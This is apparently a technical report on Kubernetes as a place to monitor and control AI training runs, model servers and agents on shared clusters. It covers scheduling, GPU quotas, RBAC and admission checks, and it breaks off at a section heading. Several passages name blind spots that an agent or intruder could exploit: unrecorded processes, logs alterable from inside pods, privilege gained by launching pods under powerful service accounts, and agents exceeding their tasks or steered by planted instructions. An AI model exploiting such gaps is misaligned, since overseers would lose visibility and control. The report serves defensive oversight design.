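# Container orchestration and the automated oversight of AI workloads on shared clusters

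## How a shared cluster runs containers

In container orchestration, a program called an orchestrator automatically places, starts, supervises and stops software across a pool of machines. The software is packed in containers. The most widely used orchestrator is Kubernetes, an open-source project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which is part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Many organisations that first adopted Kubernetes for websites and business applications now also use it to train AI models, serve them to users and run AI agents.

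An orchestrator determines which machine a job runs on, what the job is allowed to access and when it ends. Anyone who wants to supervise AI systems automatically cares about these decisions, so the orchestrator is a natural place to attach monitoring and controls. In this report, "job" means any AI workload that someone submits to the cluster, and "the Job object" means the specific Kubernetes object called Job.

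### Containers, pods and nodes

A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, network and resources. It starts from an image, a package containing a program and the libraries it needs, so the same image can run on a laptop or a rented server. Unlike a virtual machine, which boots its own operating system, a container normally shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on its machine. A flaw in that kernel can therefore expose the other programs running there.

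The pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes starts and stops. It consists of one or more containers that share a network address. Many pods hold a single container, while others add a sidecar, a helper container that does tasks such as forwarding logs or monitoring the health of the main program.

A cluster is a set of machines that an orchestrator manages as one pool. Each machine, physical or virtual, is a node. The control plane is the set of programs that store the cluster's desired state and work to achieve it. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes its main parts. The API server handles requests to read or change the cluster's state, and a database, usually etcd, stores that state. A scheduler picks nodes for new pods, and controllers work to keep the cluster in the state its users asked for. Large production clusters often reserve separate nodes for the control plane, while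 small ones may run it on the same nodes as users' jobs. In a managed cloud service, the provider runs the control plane, so most customers never see it.

### From a request to a running process

To test a model in a single pod, a researcher writes a specification that names the image, the memory and the number of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation), and sends it to the API server. The API server checks who she is and whether she is allowed to create the pod, runs any further checks the operator has installed, and stores the specification. At this point the pod exists only as a record, in a phase called Pending.

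The Kubernetes scheduler looks for pods that have not been assigned to a node (a machine in the cluster) and assigns each one to a suitable node. It takes into account the resources the pod needs, any hardware or policy constraints, where the data is and how jobs might interfere with each other. It then makes a small change to the stored record, called a "binding", that assigns the pod to the node. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, a pod is bound only once and never moves to another node.

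Every node runs a program called the kubelet. (The documentation calls it an agent, but it is unrelated to AI agents.) When a pod is bound to its node, the kubelet passes the pod's specification to the container runtime, which downloads the image and starts the processes. A network plugin gives the pod its address. The kubelet then reports to the API server, and the pod's phase changes to Running.

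Within the control plane, only the API server accesses the database directly, according to LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* The scheduler, the controllers and the kubelets all read and change the stored state through it, so a check or a record at the API server covers every such change. This helps with oversight, but only of the stored state. Once the researcher's process is running, its calculations, its file writes and most of its network connections bypass the API server. The kubelet does not manage containers that Kubernetes did not create, so a process that an intruder starts directly on a node has no pod record. The pod's phase is also a coarse signal, since a healthy model server and one under an attacker's control would both show as Running.

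### Why a dead pod comes back

Kubernetes' *Controllers* explains how a controller works with the example of a thermostat. Someone sets a temperature (the desired state), and the thermostat measures the room (the current state) and turns the heating on or off to close the gap. A controller repeatedly makes the same kind of comparison and correction for one aspect of a cluster, in a cycle engineers call the reconciliation loop.

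A team that wants three copies of a model server creates a Deployment, an object that specifies how many identical pods to run, and sets the number to three. If the program in one pod crashes, the kubelet restarts the container on the same node. If the program keeps crashing, the kubelet doubles the wait before each restart, from 10 seconds up to a maximum of five minutes. It resets the delay once the container has run for ten minutes without crashing.

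When a node dies, its kubelet can no longer restart containers. After a timeout, the control plane marks the node's pods for deletion. The Deployment's controller then counts two pods instead of the specified three and sends the API server a request to create another. The scheduler binds the new pod to a working node, and that node's kubelet starts it. The replacement is nearly identical and can have the same name, but it has a new unique identifier. Any temporary storage tied to the old pod is lost, along with any evidence of the pod's behaviour stored there.

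An overseer cannot permanently stop a job just by killing its pods, because the controller replaces missing pods regardless of why they are missing. It replaces a pod that the overseer killed on suspicion just as it replaces one lost when its machine failed. To end the job for good, the overseer must change the desired state, for instance by deleting the Deployment.

The same design also allows automated oversight. Kubernetes lets anyone with sufficient permission add new controllers, which can run in pods or outside the cluster. An operator could write a controller whose desired state is a rule, such as "no agent runs without a logging sidecar", and that removes whatever breaks the rule. According to the documentation, a cluster may never reach a stable state, so such a controller could not treat every change as suspicious.

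### Training runs, model servers and agents

AI jobs differ in how long they last and in how far an operator can trust what goes on inside them.

A training run uses large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers. It may run on thousands of nodes for days or weeks, and its pods depend on each other, so losing a few can delay the rest. Its code mostly comes from the organisation's own engineers and from libraries they chose, and the operator can in principle read it before the run starts.

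A model server holds a trained model and uses it to answer requests, a task known as inference. It runs indefinitely, as interchangeable copies whose number rises and falls with demand. Here too the operator knows the code in advance, but the input comes from strangers. The pod also often holds the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief would want.

*A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as programs that use language models, together with tools and outside information, to carry out tasks automatically. The Kubernetes project's post on its Agent Sandbox, a new type of object for such workloads, describes them as long-lived, mostly idle workspaces with a persistent identity, in which a model writes and runs code. Older Kubernetes objects suit such workspaces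 poorly. An engineer can build something similar by combining three of them for every agent, but the post calls that an "operational nightmare" at scale. A new pod also takes about a second to start, which is a nuisance when a user is waiting for an idle agent to resume, so the project keeps a pool of pods ready in advance.

Oversight is difficult because an operator approves an agent's pod, as an image and a list of resources, before the agent has written the code that matters. The agent may write that code in response to a web page that nobody at the organisation has read. The pod is also often only the agent's workspace, while the model that directs the agent runs in a model server elsewhere on the cluster or at another company.

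These categories mix in practice. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, often has the model use tools and run code during training. *What's new in GKE at Next '26* (Bradstock and Singh, 2026) announces a sandbox for this step on Google's managed Kubernetes service. A sandbox is an environment meant to confine untrusted code more strictly than an ordinary container does. Such a training run contains agents, so it is a mistake for an operator to trust it as much as ordinary training code.

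### Why organisations share clusters

AI chips are expensive and demand for them is uneven. If a company gave each team its own machines, some teams would wait while other teams' chips sat idle. On a shared cluster, the same node can prepare data at night and serve users' requests in the morning. The teams or customers that share a cluster are called its tenants. Kubernetes divides the cluster among them using namespaces, which are named partitions that can have their own permissions and quotas.

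A test at Google shows how fast the mix of workloads on a cluster can change. Massri and Różacki (2025), in *How Google Does It*, report filling half of a 130,000-node cluster with 65,000 low-priority pods for batch work. They then submitted eight fine-tuning jobs, which adapt existing models, totaling 104,000 pods. The system removed 39,000 of the batch pods in 93 seconds to make room. Next they added a user-facing inference service, which grew to 52,000 pods and displaced the remaining batch work and some of the fine-tuning, which returned when the service shrank. The cluster created and placed up to 1,000 pods a second. No human can review events at that rate, so any oversight of such a cluster must be largely automatic.

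That test was experimental, at twice the size Google officially supported, and most of its customers run far smaller clusters. The conventional design limit is 5,000 nodes, but Massri and Różacki report many customers with between 20,000 and 65,000. In April 2026 Bradstock and Singh announced, for selected customers, a single control plane that could manage a million chips on 256,000 nodes in several regions. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but Amazon's cloud division also describes very large clusters. *Kubernetes Is Strengthening its Position as the AI Platform of Choice* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that the division's head of containers told a conference in November 2026 that AI workloads can start tens of thousands of GPU machines per cluster, and that "things break at that scale".

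The best recent figure for adoption is from CNCF's annual survey (2026), in which 66% of organisations that host generative AI models used Kubernetes for some or all of their inference. People tend to quote this figure too broadly. Bradstock and Singh, for example, write that 66% of organisations rely on Kubernetes for generative AI applications and agents, which drops the condition that the organisations host models. In the same survey, 44% of organisations ran no AI or machine-learning work on Kubernetes. I expect even the narrow figure to be somewhat high for the industry as a whole, because CNCF promotes Kubernetes and 98% of the organisations it surveyed had already adopted the family of techniques that includes containers.

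Bradstock and Singh propose their very large control plane for organisations that have split their machines into hundreds of disconnected clusters. Merging those clusters would simplify oversight, because an operator could set a rule once instead of hundreds of times. But a mistake in that rule, or an intruder in the control plane, would then reach every machine.

### How a job misbehaves

A misbehaving job does something that its owner or the cluster's operator did not authorise. The cause may be an error, an outsider or the choices of an AI agent, and which of these it is greatly affects what an operator can see.

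Faulty jobs are the easiest to spot, because Kubernetes was designed with them in mind. A wrong setting, too little memory or a bug makes a container exit, restart and exit again, and the cluster labels this pattern a crash loop. A sample listing in the Kubernetes documentation shows a pod with 200 restarts in a little over two days.

A job can waste resources without ever crashing. Vaughan-Nichols describes a distributed training job for which only some of the workers fit on the cluster. Those workers occupy their GPUs but make no progress while they wait for the rest, and each of their pods can look healthy. To find the problem, the operator needs measurements of useful work, which a list of running pods does not include.

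When an outsider takes over a job, for instance through a flaw in a model server or a tampered software library, the job's specification can stay unchanged. The intruder inherits the pod's identity, permissions and network access. The job's behaviour does change, with new processes, unusual requests and connections to destinations it had never contacted before.

An agent that acts beyond its task may not even show that contrast, because nobody has broken in, its credentials are genuine, and it normally runs new code and opens unfamiliar connections. A pod's specification lists images and resources but has no field for the job's purpose, so the cluster can't check the agent's conduct against its task unless someone writes the limits down separately. In some cases, an agent exceeds its task because an outsider is steering it, for example through instructions planted in a document. An operator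 who sees the resulting traffic will probably have to contain the job first and work out the cause afterwards.

### Where oversight can attach

The first chance to check a job comes before it starts, when the API server can refuse or change a request before storing it. Kubernetes also offers scheduling gates, which are marks on a pod that keep the scheduler from placing it until they are removed. Their documented use is to hold a set of pods until all of them exist, but an approval system could use them to hold an agent until a reviewer approves it. Checks at this stage use few resources and can be strict, but they provide little information about code that the agent has yet to write.

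A monitor can run in the same pod as a job or on the node while the job executes. The documentation describes a watcher sidecar that restarts every container in its pod when the main program fails, which suits training jobs that are hard to reschedule. This is weaker as a security measure because the restart keeps the pod's storage volumes, so a harmful file can survive it, and because the watcher shares a pod with the program it watches. A monitor on the node is more isolated from the job, though it still depends on the node being sound.

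The network is a separate place to intervene, because a job must send traffic to reach another tenant, the control plane or the internet. Controls on egress, the traffic that leaves a pod or a cluster, can limit the damage whatever the reason for the traffic, and operators can apply them without understanding the job's code.

Two kinds of records help operators detect and investigate suspicious activity. The API server can keep an audit log of requests to the cluster, including who made them and what resulted. Containers and nodes produce telemetry, the measurements and event records that a monitoring system collects about activity on the machines. An investigator will usually need both to trace a suspicious process to the person or agent that launched it.

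Finally, when Kubernetes stops a pod, it gives the pod 30 seconds by default to shut down cleanly. That is reasonable for a web server, but it is a long time to leave a hostile program running. An operator can force the pod to stop sooner, but only if its node still responds. If a node loses contact with the cluster, Kubernetes eventually sets the phase of its pods to Failed, even though their processes may still be running.

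## Sharing processors among AI jobs

On most AI clusters, GPUs run out before other resources, so much of the scheduling is deciding who gets them and for how long. The scheduler also records these decisions, so an overseer can see which team holds which hardware.

### Requesting a GPU

Kubernetes can count ordinary processors (CPUs) and memory by itself, but not GPUs. The GPU's manufacturer usually supplies a device plugin, a program that runs on each node and reports the number of GPUs there to the kubelet. When a researcher requests two GPUs in her pod's specification, the scheduler finds a node with two free, and the plugin helps connect two particular cards to her container. The request specifies only how many GPUs she needs, so if she needs one with a lot of memory, she has to rely on labels that the operator has put on the nodes.

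A newer mechanism, Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA), lets the researcher describe the device she needs. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Resource Allocation*, DRA became stable in version 1.35, and operators can no longer turn it off. A driver publishes an inventory of the devices on each node, with attributes such as memory size. An administrator or the driver defines device classes, such as one for cheap GPUs and one for fast ones. The researcher writes a claim that selects from a class, and Kubernetes allocates a matching device and places the pod on a node that can reach it. Several pods can share a device by referring to the same claim, which device plugins do not support.

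DRA gives an overseer somewhat better records than a device plugin does. A claim is stored in the cluster's state and shows which device Kubernetes allocated and to which pod. With a device plugin, the pod's specification gives only the number of GPUs, so the overseer has to query the node to find out which ones were allocated.

### Splitting one GPU

A small model server may need only a fraction of a GPU, so operators often put several jobs on one card. The simplest method is time slicing, in which the jobs take turns using the whole GPU. Their memory is not partitioned, so one job can fill it and cause the others to fail. A serious fault in one job can also bring down the others. Time slicing also makes the records harder to interpret, because an operator can configure the device plugin to advertise one physical GPU as four. A pod that requests "one GPU" on that node may then share the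 card with three other pods.

Some GPUs also support hardware partitions. NVIDIA's version, Multi-Instance GPU, divides a card into as many as seven instances, each with its own compute units and memory. A job in one instance cannot use up the memory of another, and most faults stay inside the instance where they occur. The drawback is inflexibility, since instances come only in fixed sizes and a job cannot use the idle instance next to it.

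Jobs on separate hardware partitions of a GPU still run on the same node and use the same GPU driver, and in ordinary containers they also share the node's kernel. An operator who puts two tenants that do not trust each other on one card therefore needs additional protection.

### Starting all of a job or none of it

Suppose a cluster has 12 free GPUs and two teams each submit a training job that needs eight pods with one GPU each. The standard Kubernetes scheduler has traditionally placed pods one at a time. If it alternates between the jobs, each job gets six GPUs and waits for two more. Neither can start, because the pods in this kind of training have to exchange results at every step. All 12 GPUs are then occupied but idle, and the deadlock can last until someone removes one job. Google's *Kubernetes goes AI-First* (2026) describes such deadlocks as a frequent problem in distributed training.

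The remedy is gang scheduling, which starts all of a job's pods together or none of them. Kueue, an open-source queue manager for Kubernetes, does this by holding a job back before its pods reach the scheduler. It admits the job only if the pods' total request fits within the available quota. In the example, the first job needs 8 of 12 GPUs, so Kueue admits it. The second also needs 8, but only 4 remain, so it waits without occupying any GPUs, and a smaller job can use those 4.

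Kueue's basic check compares a request with a quota set by an administrator. A job can therefore pass the check and still not run properly if a node has failed or the free GPUs are spread across racks with slow connections between them. Kueue has settings that require a job's pods to run within one rack or block of machines. Volcano, another open-source project, is itself a scheduler and deals with this at a later stage, placing a group's pods only once it has found room for the minimum number the group needs.

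Kueue's *Cluster Queue* describes two queueing policies, both of which sort jobs by priority and then by age. Under the strict policy, a job that does not fit blocks every job behind it, even those small enough to run. The default policy lets those smaller jobs go ahead, which keeps the GPUs busy, but a steady stream of them could delay a large training run for a very long time. De Macedo Souza (2026) points out in *Configure admission fair sharing in Red Hat build of Kueue 1.4* that first-in, first-out admission can also starve one tenant in favour of another.

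### Quotas, borrowing and preemption

In Kueue, an administrator gives each team a queue with a nominal quota, which is the amount of each resource the team can count on. Queues can belong to a cohort, a group whose members may borrow each other's unused quota. In the documentation's example, one team has a quota of 9 CPUs and another has 12. If the second team is running nothing, the first can use all 21.

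An administrator can limit how many processors a team borrows. In an example from Kueue's *Administer Cluster Quotas*, a team has a quota of 9 and a borrowing limit of 6, so it can never use more than 15. The limit is useful for oversight as well as fairness. Kueue sets no borrowing limit by default, so an agent with permission to submit jobs could take every idle processor in the cohort. Kueue also ignores jobs that do not name a queue by default, so quotas do not constrain anyone who can submit such jobs.

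When the owner of borrowed quota wants it back, Kueue can either wait for the borrower's job to finish or preempt it, which means evicting a running job to make room for another. Kueue's *Preemption* gives the order in which it considers jobs for eviction: those from queues that are borrowing, then those with the lowest priority, then those it admitted most recently. Once Kueue has a list of jobs to evict, it goes back through the list and removes any it doesn't need to evict.

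Preemption can look like a failure or a deliberate kill, since the pods disappear in each case. Kueue therefore records the reason on the evicted job, with an identifier for the job that displaced it. An investigator can use this record to rule out a deliberate kill. But preemption, like any other loss of a pod, can accidentally destroy evidence. Monitoring pods also need a high priority, because a burst of more important jobs might otherwise displace them.

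The Kubernetes scheduler currently cannot preempt a pod to free a device that the pod holds through Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA). A more urgent pod has to wait until the first one ends or someone deletes it, so an idle agent could keep a GPU from an urgent job for days.

### A fair-share calculation

Quotas settle what each team is owed, but not who should get the spare capacity when several teams want to borrow it. For this Kueue gives each queue a share value, and Kueue's current API documentation defines it as follows:

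share = (largest ratio, across all resources, of usage above quota to lendable resources) ÷ weight

The lendable resources are those the cohort's members make available to each other, and the weight lets an administrator favour some teams. A team within its quota has a share of zero. A team with a weight of zero that borrows anything gets the highest possible share, which puts it last in line.

For example, three teams might share a cohort with 100 GPUs and 1,000 CPUs. No team has limited what it lends, so all the GPUs and CPUs count as lendable, and every team has a weight of 1. The robotics team is away, and the other two are using its GPUs.

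| Team | GPUs in use (quota) | CPUs in use (quota) | GPU ratio | CPU ratio | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 55 (40) | 440 (400) | 15/100 = 0.15 | 40/1,000 = 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Language | 45 (40) | 500 (400) | 5/100 = 0.05 | 100/1,000 = 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Robotics | 0 (20) | 0 (200) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula takes whichever ratio is larger, so the vision team's share comes from its GPUs and the language team's from its CPUs. If GPUs became free while both teams had jobs waiting, Kueue would favour the language team. Doubling the vision team's weight would halve its share to 0.075, and Kueue would then favour the vision team instead.

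Suppose that no GPUs are free and the language team submits a job that needs 5 GPUs and 10 CPUs. Running it would bring the team's GPU ratio to 0.10 and its CPU ratio to 0.11, so its share would be 0.11. The vision team is running eleven identical jobs of 5 GPUs and 40 CPUs each, and losing one would lower its share from 0.15 to 0.10. If the operator allows preemption between teams, whether Kueue evicts one of these jobs depends on which of two rules the operator has chosen. The cautious rule compares the language team's new share with the vision team's share after the eviction, and forbids the eviction because 0.11 is more than 0.10. The other rule uses the vision team's share before the eviction, and allows the eviction because 0.11 is less than 0.15. If the operator lists both rules, Kueue tries the cautious one first and falls back on the other.

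The vision team cannot then take its GPUs back from the language team. Running the evicted job again would raise the vision team's share to 0.15, above the language team's 0.11, so both rules forbid it. Kueue's *Fair Sharing* proves that, in general, two jobs cannot displace each other in turn. Under either rule, a job can displace another only if its team would end up with a smaller share than the other team had before the eviction, and two teams' shares cannot each be smaller than the other. The proof assumes that admitting a job always raises its team's share, and nobody has yet extended it to cohorts nested inside other cohorts.

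Volcano instead divides the whole cluster, not just the borrowed part. In one of the modes described in its *Queue Resource Management*, each queue is initially entitled to a share of the cluster's resources proportional to its weight. With weights of 2, 2 and 1, the three teams above would be entitled to 40, 40 and 20 GPUs, and Volcano would recalculate these shares whenever the cluster grew or shrank.

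### Past usage, and a comparison with Slurm

Kueue's share value measures only current usage, so a team that used half the cluster all last week and stopped this morning has a share of zero. Operators who think this is unfair can use a separate Kueue method that orders waiting jobs by past usage. The sample configuration in Kueue's *Admission Fair Sharing* gives usage a half-life of 168 hours, so an hour of processor time counts half as much after a week and a quarter as much after two. De Macedo Souza notes that this method never evicts running jobs.

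Slurm, an older scheduler that many universities and supercomputing centres use, has long taken past usage into account. A design note from OpenPBS, a similar scheduler, gives a formula that it credits to Slurm's documentation, in which a user's score is 2^−(usage ÷ share). A user who has used nothing scores 1, one who has used her share scores 0.5, and one who has used twice her share scores 0.25. Each user's usage also lowers the scores of others in her group. In the note's example, Suzy has a larger share than Bob and has used less, but scores well below him because of a heavy user in her group.

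Slurm users normally set a time limit for each job, which the scheduler uses to plan ahead, and their programs usually run under their own operating-system accounts. On Kubernetes a deadline is optional, and the processes in a container often run under a generic account, so an investigator has to trace the pod back to a person. Slurm's records otherwise have much the same limits as those of Kubernetes, because they cover the resources a job received but not what it did with them.

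### What the scheduler's records leave out

For a job that goes through Kueue, the cluster's records include the team, the container image, the hardware requested, and when the job entered the queue and started running. They show how long the job has run so far, but they show how long it should run only if someone has specified this. They do not include the data, the model or the reason for the work. The same image on the same eight GPUs could fine-tune a model to answer customers' questions or to write malware. A job's name and labels might suggest a purpose, but the person or agent who submitted the job chose them.

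Kueue's fair-share calculation counts the resources that pods request as "usage", so a job that reserves 50 GPUs and leaves them idle counts the same as one that uses them heavily. An intruder who took over a running job and used its GPUs to mine cryptocurrency would not change the job's recorded usage. Measurements from the GPUs themselves can narrow down what a job is doing, but they come from a different part of the system.

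These records are still useful for catching jobs of the wrong size. If a team says it is running a small evaluation but its job requests 512 GPUs, an automated check can flag the mismatch before the job starts. Quotas also limit how much computing power a misbehaving job can get, whatever its purpose.

### Schedulers inside pods

Some AI software, such as Ray, a popular open-source framework for distributed Python programs, does its own scheduling inside pods that Kubernetes has already started. On Kubernetes, a Ray cluster typically consists of a head pod and worker pods. Researchers send tasks to the head pod, and Ray distributes them among processes in the worker pods.

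Five researchers might run 200,000 tasks in a month on a Ray cluster with one head pod and eight worker pods. Kubernetes would show only nine pods, all running and healthy since the first day, and its scheduler would have no record of which researcher ran which task. All the tasks in a pod normally share its network address and its service account (the identity it uses when it calls the API server), so an operator cannot use ordinary Kubernetes permissions to give one of them less access than another. Ray does track how many CPUs and GPUs each task has requested, but it uses these numbers mainly to decide where to run tasks and does not stop a task from using more CPU than it requested.

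Ray has its own logs and dashboard, and an operator who collects their data can recover much of the missing information. But this data is weaker evidence than control plane records, because the programs that write it run in the same pods as the tasks, and a task that gains control of its pod may be able to alter the logs. Banning Ray would be impractical for most operators because it is now standard on AI platforms. Google's *AI Conformant Clusters in GKE* (2025) lists reliable support for frameworks such as Ray and Kubeflow among the features of its certified Kubernetes service.

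### One Job object per agent run

Some reinforcement learning systems give Kubernetes much more detail. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that trains a model by having it attempt tasks as an agent, such as fixing a bug in a software project. Each attempt, called a rollout, runs as its own Job, the Kubernetes object for work that is supposed to finish.

The training program registers a batch of rollouts with a central service called the gateway. A controller checks the gateway regularly and, for each waiting rollout without a Job object, creates one from a template. The agent inside the Job's pod sends its requests to the model through the gateway, at an address that contains the rollout's identifier. This lets the gateway record each prompt and response under the right rollout, and the training program later collects these records to update the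 model. If the controller loses contact with Kubernetes, it lists all its Job objects again and corrects any differences, as the controllers described earlier do.

An overseer of such a system can trace a suspicious pod to every model call its agent made, or trace a strange response back to its pod. The system's developers also use the records for monitoring, and have had AI agents search them for signs of cheating. They chose Job objects mainly because of cost, rather than for oversight. Comparable frameworks rent sandboxes from commercial services, which are expensive at this scale, while Job objects let users run agents on their own machines. An agent's run in a rented sandbox may not appear in the operator's cluster at all.

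The separation is incomplete because an agent can start subagents within its rollout, which Kubernetes still represents as one Job object. The trainer is also built on VERL, which normally uses Ray, so the training half of the system may have the blind spot that the agent half avoids. After a network failure, the gateway and Kubernetes can temporarily report different statuses for a rollout, so an automated check should not treat every mismatch as an attack.

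The number of Job objects can become a burden. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a search agent on batches of 512 questions with four attempts at each. At one Job object per attempt, a single training step would need 2,048 of them. The control plane would have to create, track and eventually delete them all, and any monitoring system would have to handle the same volume.

### How large the clusters get

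The largest publicly documented Kubernetes cluster by the end of 2025 was Google's 130,000-node test, which the Kubernetes Podcast (2025) called a new public record. To reach that size, Google replaced etcd with a storage system based on Spanner, its distributed database. The 256,000 nodes Google announced in April 2026 are a capacity, not the size of a cluster that someone has run. AI companies do not generally publish the size of their clusters, so there may be larger ones.

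A node count is also a poor guide to computing power, because one node may have eight GPUs and another none. It is a better guide to the volume of records for oversight, since each node has its own kubelet, which reports on that node's pods.

### What AI conformance certifies

An organisation that moves its jobs between clouds cannot assume that DRA or gang scheduling will work the same way on each. In November 2025, CNCF launched the Kubernetes AI Conformance certification programme to address this. According to InfoQ (2025), the first version required support for DRA and gang scheduling, and also covered storage for large datasets and networking for distributed training. The requirements change with each Kubernetes release. Microsoft (2025) explains that a new requirement starts as a recommendation and may later become mandatory.

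CNCF (2026) reported that the number of certified platforms had grown from 18 to 31 by March 2026. The requirements for version 1.35 added scheduling that considers a whole job at once and the ability to change a running pod's resources without restarting it. They also cover fast communication between pods and routing requests to model servers.

Certification guarantees less about a particular cluster than it might appear to. The platform has to support gang scheduling, but the customer may still have to install it. Google Cloud's *Why AI conformance matters for your GKE clusters* describes Kueue as an optional addition, and a customer who skips it could still run into the deadlock with 12 GPUs. Certification also began as a self-assessment. The vendor evidence in k0s' *Kubernetes AI conformance* comes from a cluster with a single GPU worker node, which is enough to show that a feature works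 but provides little evidence of how the platform behaves with thousands of GPUs and competing tenants. CNCF said in March that it planned to introduce automated tests during 2026.

CNCF also claims that the programme lets agents work "without the chance of escaping their assigned limits", but nothing in the announcement supports such a strong claim. The three new benchmarks it lists cover communication between pods, incoming requests to models and splitting inference across machines, and none tests whether a sandbox can contain an agent that tries to escape.

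## Permissions and checks before a job starts

Before the API server stores a request for a new job, it runs a series of checks that differ in what they examine and what they can reject.

### The path of a request

Suppose a researcher asks the API server to create a pod for a coding agent. The server first authenticates her, or establishes who sent the request, usually from a certificate or a token. If it can't identify her, it refuses the request with error code 401. Kubernetes has no object that represents a human user, so it relies on the issuer of her credential to supply her name and groups.

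The second step is authorisation. The API server compares the user's name, the action and the object with the permissions that administrators have granted, and refuses the request with error code 403 if no permission covers it. A cluster can have several authorisation modules, and approval from any one is enough.

Admission control is stricter, because a single rejection ends the request. It is also the first step that examines the object's contents, such as the image a pod will run. Mutating admission comes first and can change the object, for instance by adding a logging sidecar or a default memory limit. Validating admission can then only accept or refuse the result. If validation came first, a later change could break a rule the object had already passed. The API server also checks that the object is well formed before writing it to the database.

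Admission covers requests that create, change or delete an object, and requests to connect to one, such as running a command in a pod. It does not cover reads, so if an agent has permission to read a password stored in the cluster, no admission policy can stop it.

### Permissions that only add up

Most clusters authorise requests with role-based access control (RBAC). A role lists actions on kinds of objects, such as "read pods", and a binding grants that role to a person, a group or a service account. The grant can apply to one namespace or to the whole cluster.

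According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, rules can only add permissions, and there are no "deny" rules. Suppose an operator has let a research group read secrets (the objects that hold passwords and keys) in every namespace, and now wants to stop the group from reading them in one namespace. He cannot write an exception, so he has to replace the broad grant with a separate one for each of the other namespaces. To find out what an agent may do, he has to collect every binding for its account and for every group the account belongs to. A role can contain wildcards, which cover even kinds of objects that do not exist yet.

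Some permissions are broader than their names suggest. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that permission to list secrets also reveals their contents. A seemingly read-only permission on the interface to a node's kubelet lets its holder run commands in every pod on that node, bypassing admission control and the audit log. Andrew Martin, head of the security consultancy ControlPlane, says in KubeFM's *Kubernetes Security for Regulated AI Workloads* (2026) that mistakes with role bindings are easy to make. His firm built formal models to prove properties of RBAC configurations because, in his view, static analysis "just does not work". He sells this kind of expertise, but the long official list of pitfalls supports him.

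### Service accounts and tokens

A pod whose specification names no service account gets its namespace's default account. Kubernetes normally places a token for the pod's account in the pod's file system. Because many training runs and agents never need to call the API server, operators can turn off the automatic token for them so that an intruder in the pod has one fewer credential to steal.

Kubernetes can issue short-lived tokens that only one service accepts, so the API server would reject a token meant for a storage service. These limits reduce what a thief can do with a copied token. They do much less against a misbehaving job that is still running, because the kubelet gives the job a new token before the old one expires.

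Pods can also identify themselves with certificates, a feature that became stable in version 1.37, released in August 2026 (Kubernetes, 2026). An administrator installs a controller that issues and renews certificates for eligible pods, and other services can use the certificates to verify which workload is calling. The major clouds also let a pod use its service account to get short-lived cloud credentials, so an account with too many permissions can endanger systems outside the cluster.

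### What the right to create pods includes

Whoever creates a pod chooses which service account it runs under and which of the namespace's secrets it can read, so letting an agent start test pods in its team's namespace may give it more access than the operator intended. If the namespace contains an account that can publish models, the agent can start a pod under that account and publish one. The same is true if the agent can only create objects that manage pods, such as Deployments.

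Kubernetes' built-in "edit" role does not let its holder view or change roles, but it does let them run pods as any service account in the namespace and so gain that account's access. The official guidance is to treat boundaries inside a namespace as weak and to use separate namespaces for work that needs different levels of trust. An agent that can create pods should therefore work in a namespace with no valuable secrets or powerful service accounts.

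The danger extends beyond the namespace if the agent can create a privileged pod, which runs with nearly all the powers of an administrator on its node. From there, an intruder may reach other tenants' pods and their credentials. RBAC alone cannot prevent this, because it controls whether the agent can create pods, not whether those pods are privileged.

### The administrators' group

Kubernetes has a built-in group called system:masters, whose members skip authorisation altogether. Aqua Security explains that the group's unrestricted rights are written into the API server's source code, so members keep full access even if someone deletes every role and binding in the cluster. If the cluster also uses an outside authorisation service, the API server never sends it requests from members of the group to check.

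This makes the group useful for repairing a cluster with broken permissions, but dangerous for everyday work. Membership usually comes from a client certificate, and Kubernetes cannot revoke a single certificate. If one is stolen, the operator has to replace the authority that signed it or wait for the certificate to expire. No agent or monitoring program should be in this group. Identities with more permissions than they needed contributed to the intrusions of July 2026, which a later section covers.

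Martin recommends that emergency access be temporary and go through the organisation's central login system, and that operators afterwards rebuild any machine touched by the people who used it. Requests from members of system:masters still go through admission control, but anyone with their rights can normally delete the admission policies first.

### Three standard levels for pods

Admission control can stop privileged pods because it examines the pod's specification. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* defines three levels of strictness, so that operators do not have to draw up their own list of dangerous settings:

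- **Privileged** imposes no restrictions. It suits system software that has to manage the node, such as a GPU driver installer.
- **Baseline** blocks known ways for a pod to gain extra powers, including privileged containers and access to the node's files or network. An ordinary pod with default settings passes.
- **Restricted** adds current hardening practice, such as a ban on running as the root user.

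Baseline and Restricted treat Linux capabilities differently. These capabilities divide an administrator's powers into separate permissions. According to Giant Swarm's *Security policy enforcement*, Baseline limits a pod to about 14 of them. Under Restricted, each pod must drop all capabilities and may add back only the one that allows a program to listen on low-numbered network ports.

The standards only define security levels, and Kubernetes includes an admission controller to enforce them. The controller reads the required level from a label on the namespace, so anyone who can edit that label can lower the level. The standards also do not cover several things an overseer of AI jobs cares about, such as who built the image, whether the pod is sandboxed and how long it may run.

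### Custom policies and Kyverno

Operators can write rules like these as policies in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions that are either true or false. The API server evaluates CEL policies itself. Most custom checks used to need a webhook, a separate program that the API server calls during admission and must wait for. According to InfoQ (2026), CEL policies that change objects became generally available in version 1.36, so many of those changes no longer need a webhook either.

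Webhooks are still necessary for checks that need outside information. A CEL policy can compare an image's name with a list, but fetching the image's signature from a registry, the server that stores images, requires a webhook.

Kyverno, a widely used policy engine, works mainly through webhooks. It can refuse, change, create and delete objects, and a separate part of it scans objects that were in the cluster before a policy existed. Nirmata created Kyverno and donated it to CNCF in 2020. CNCF announced in *Kyverno reaches graduation after demonstrating broad enterprise adoption* (2026) that the project had graduated, which is CNCF's highest level of maturity. Kyverno policies can now use CEL throughout, so a team can use the same language for both kinds of check. Nirmata claims in *How Kyverno Strengthens Security, Compliance, and Reliability Across NVIDIA AI Platforms* (2026) that NVIDIA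 builds Kyverno into its AI platforms to enforce rules for GPU jobs.

### A rule for agent jobs

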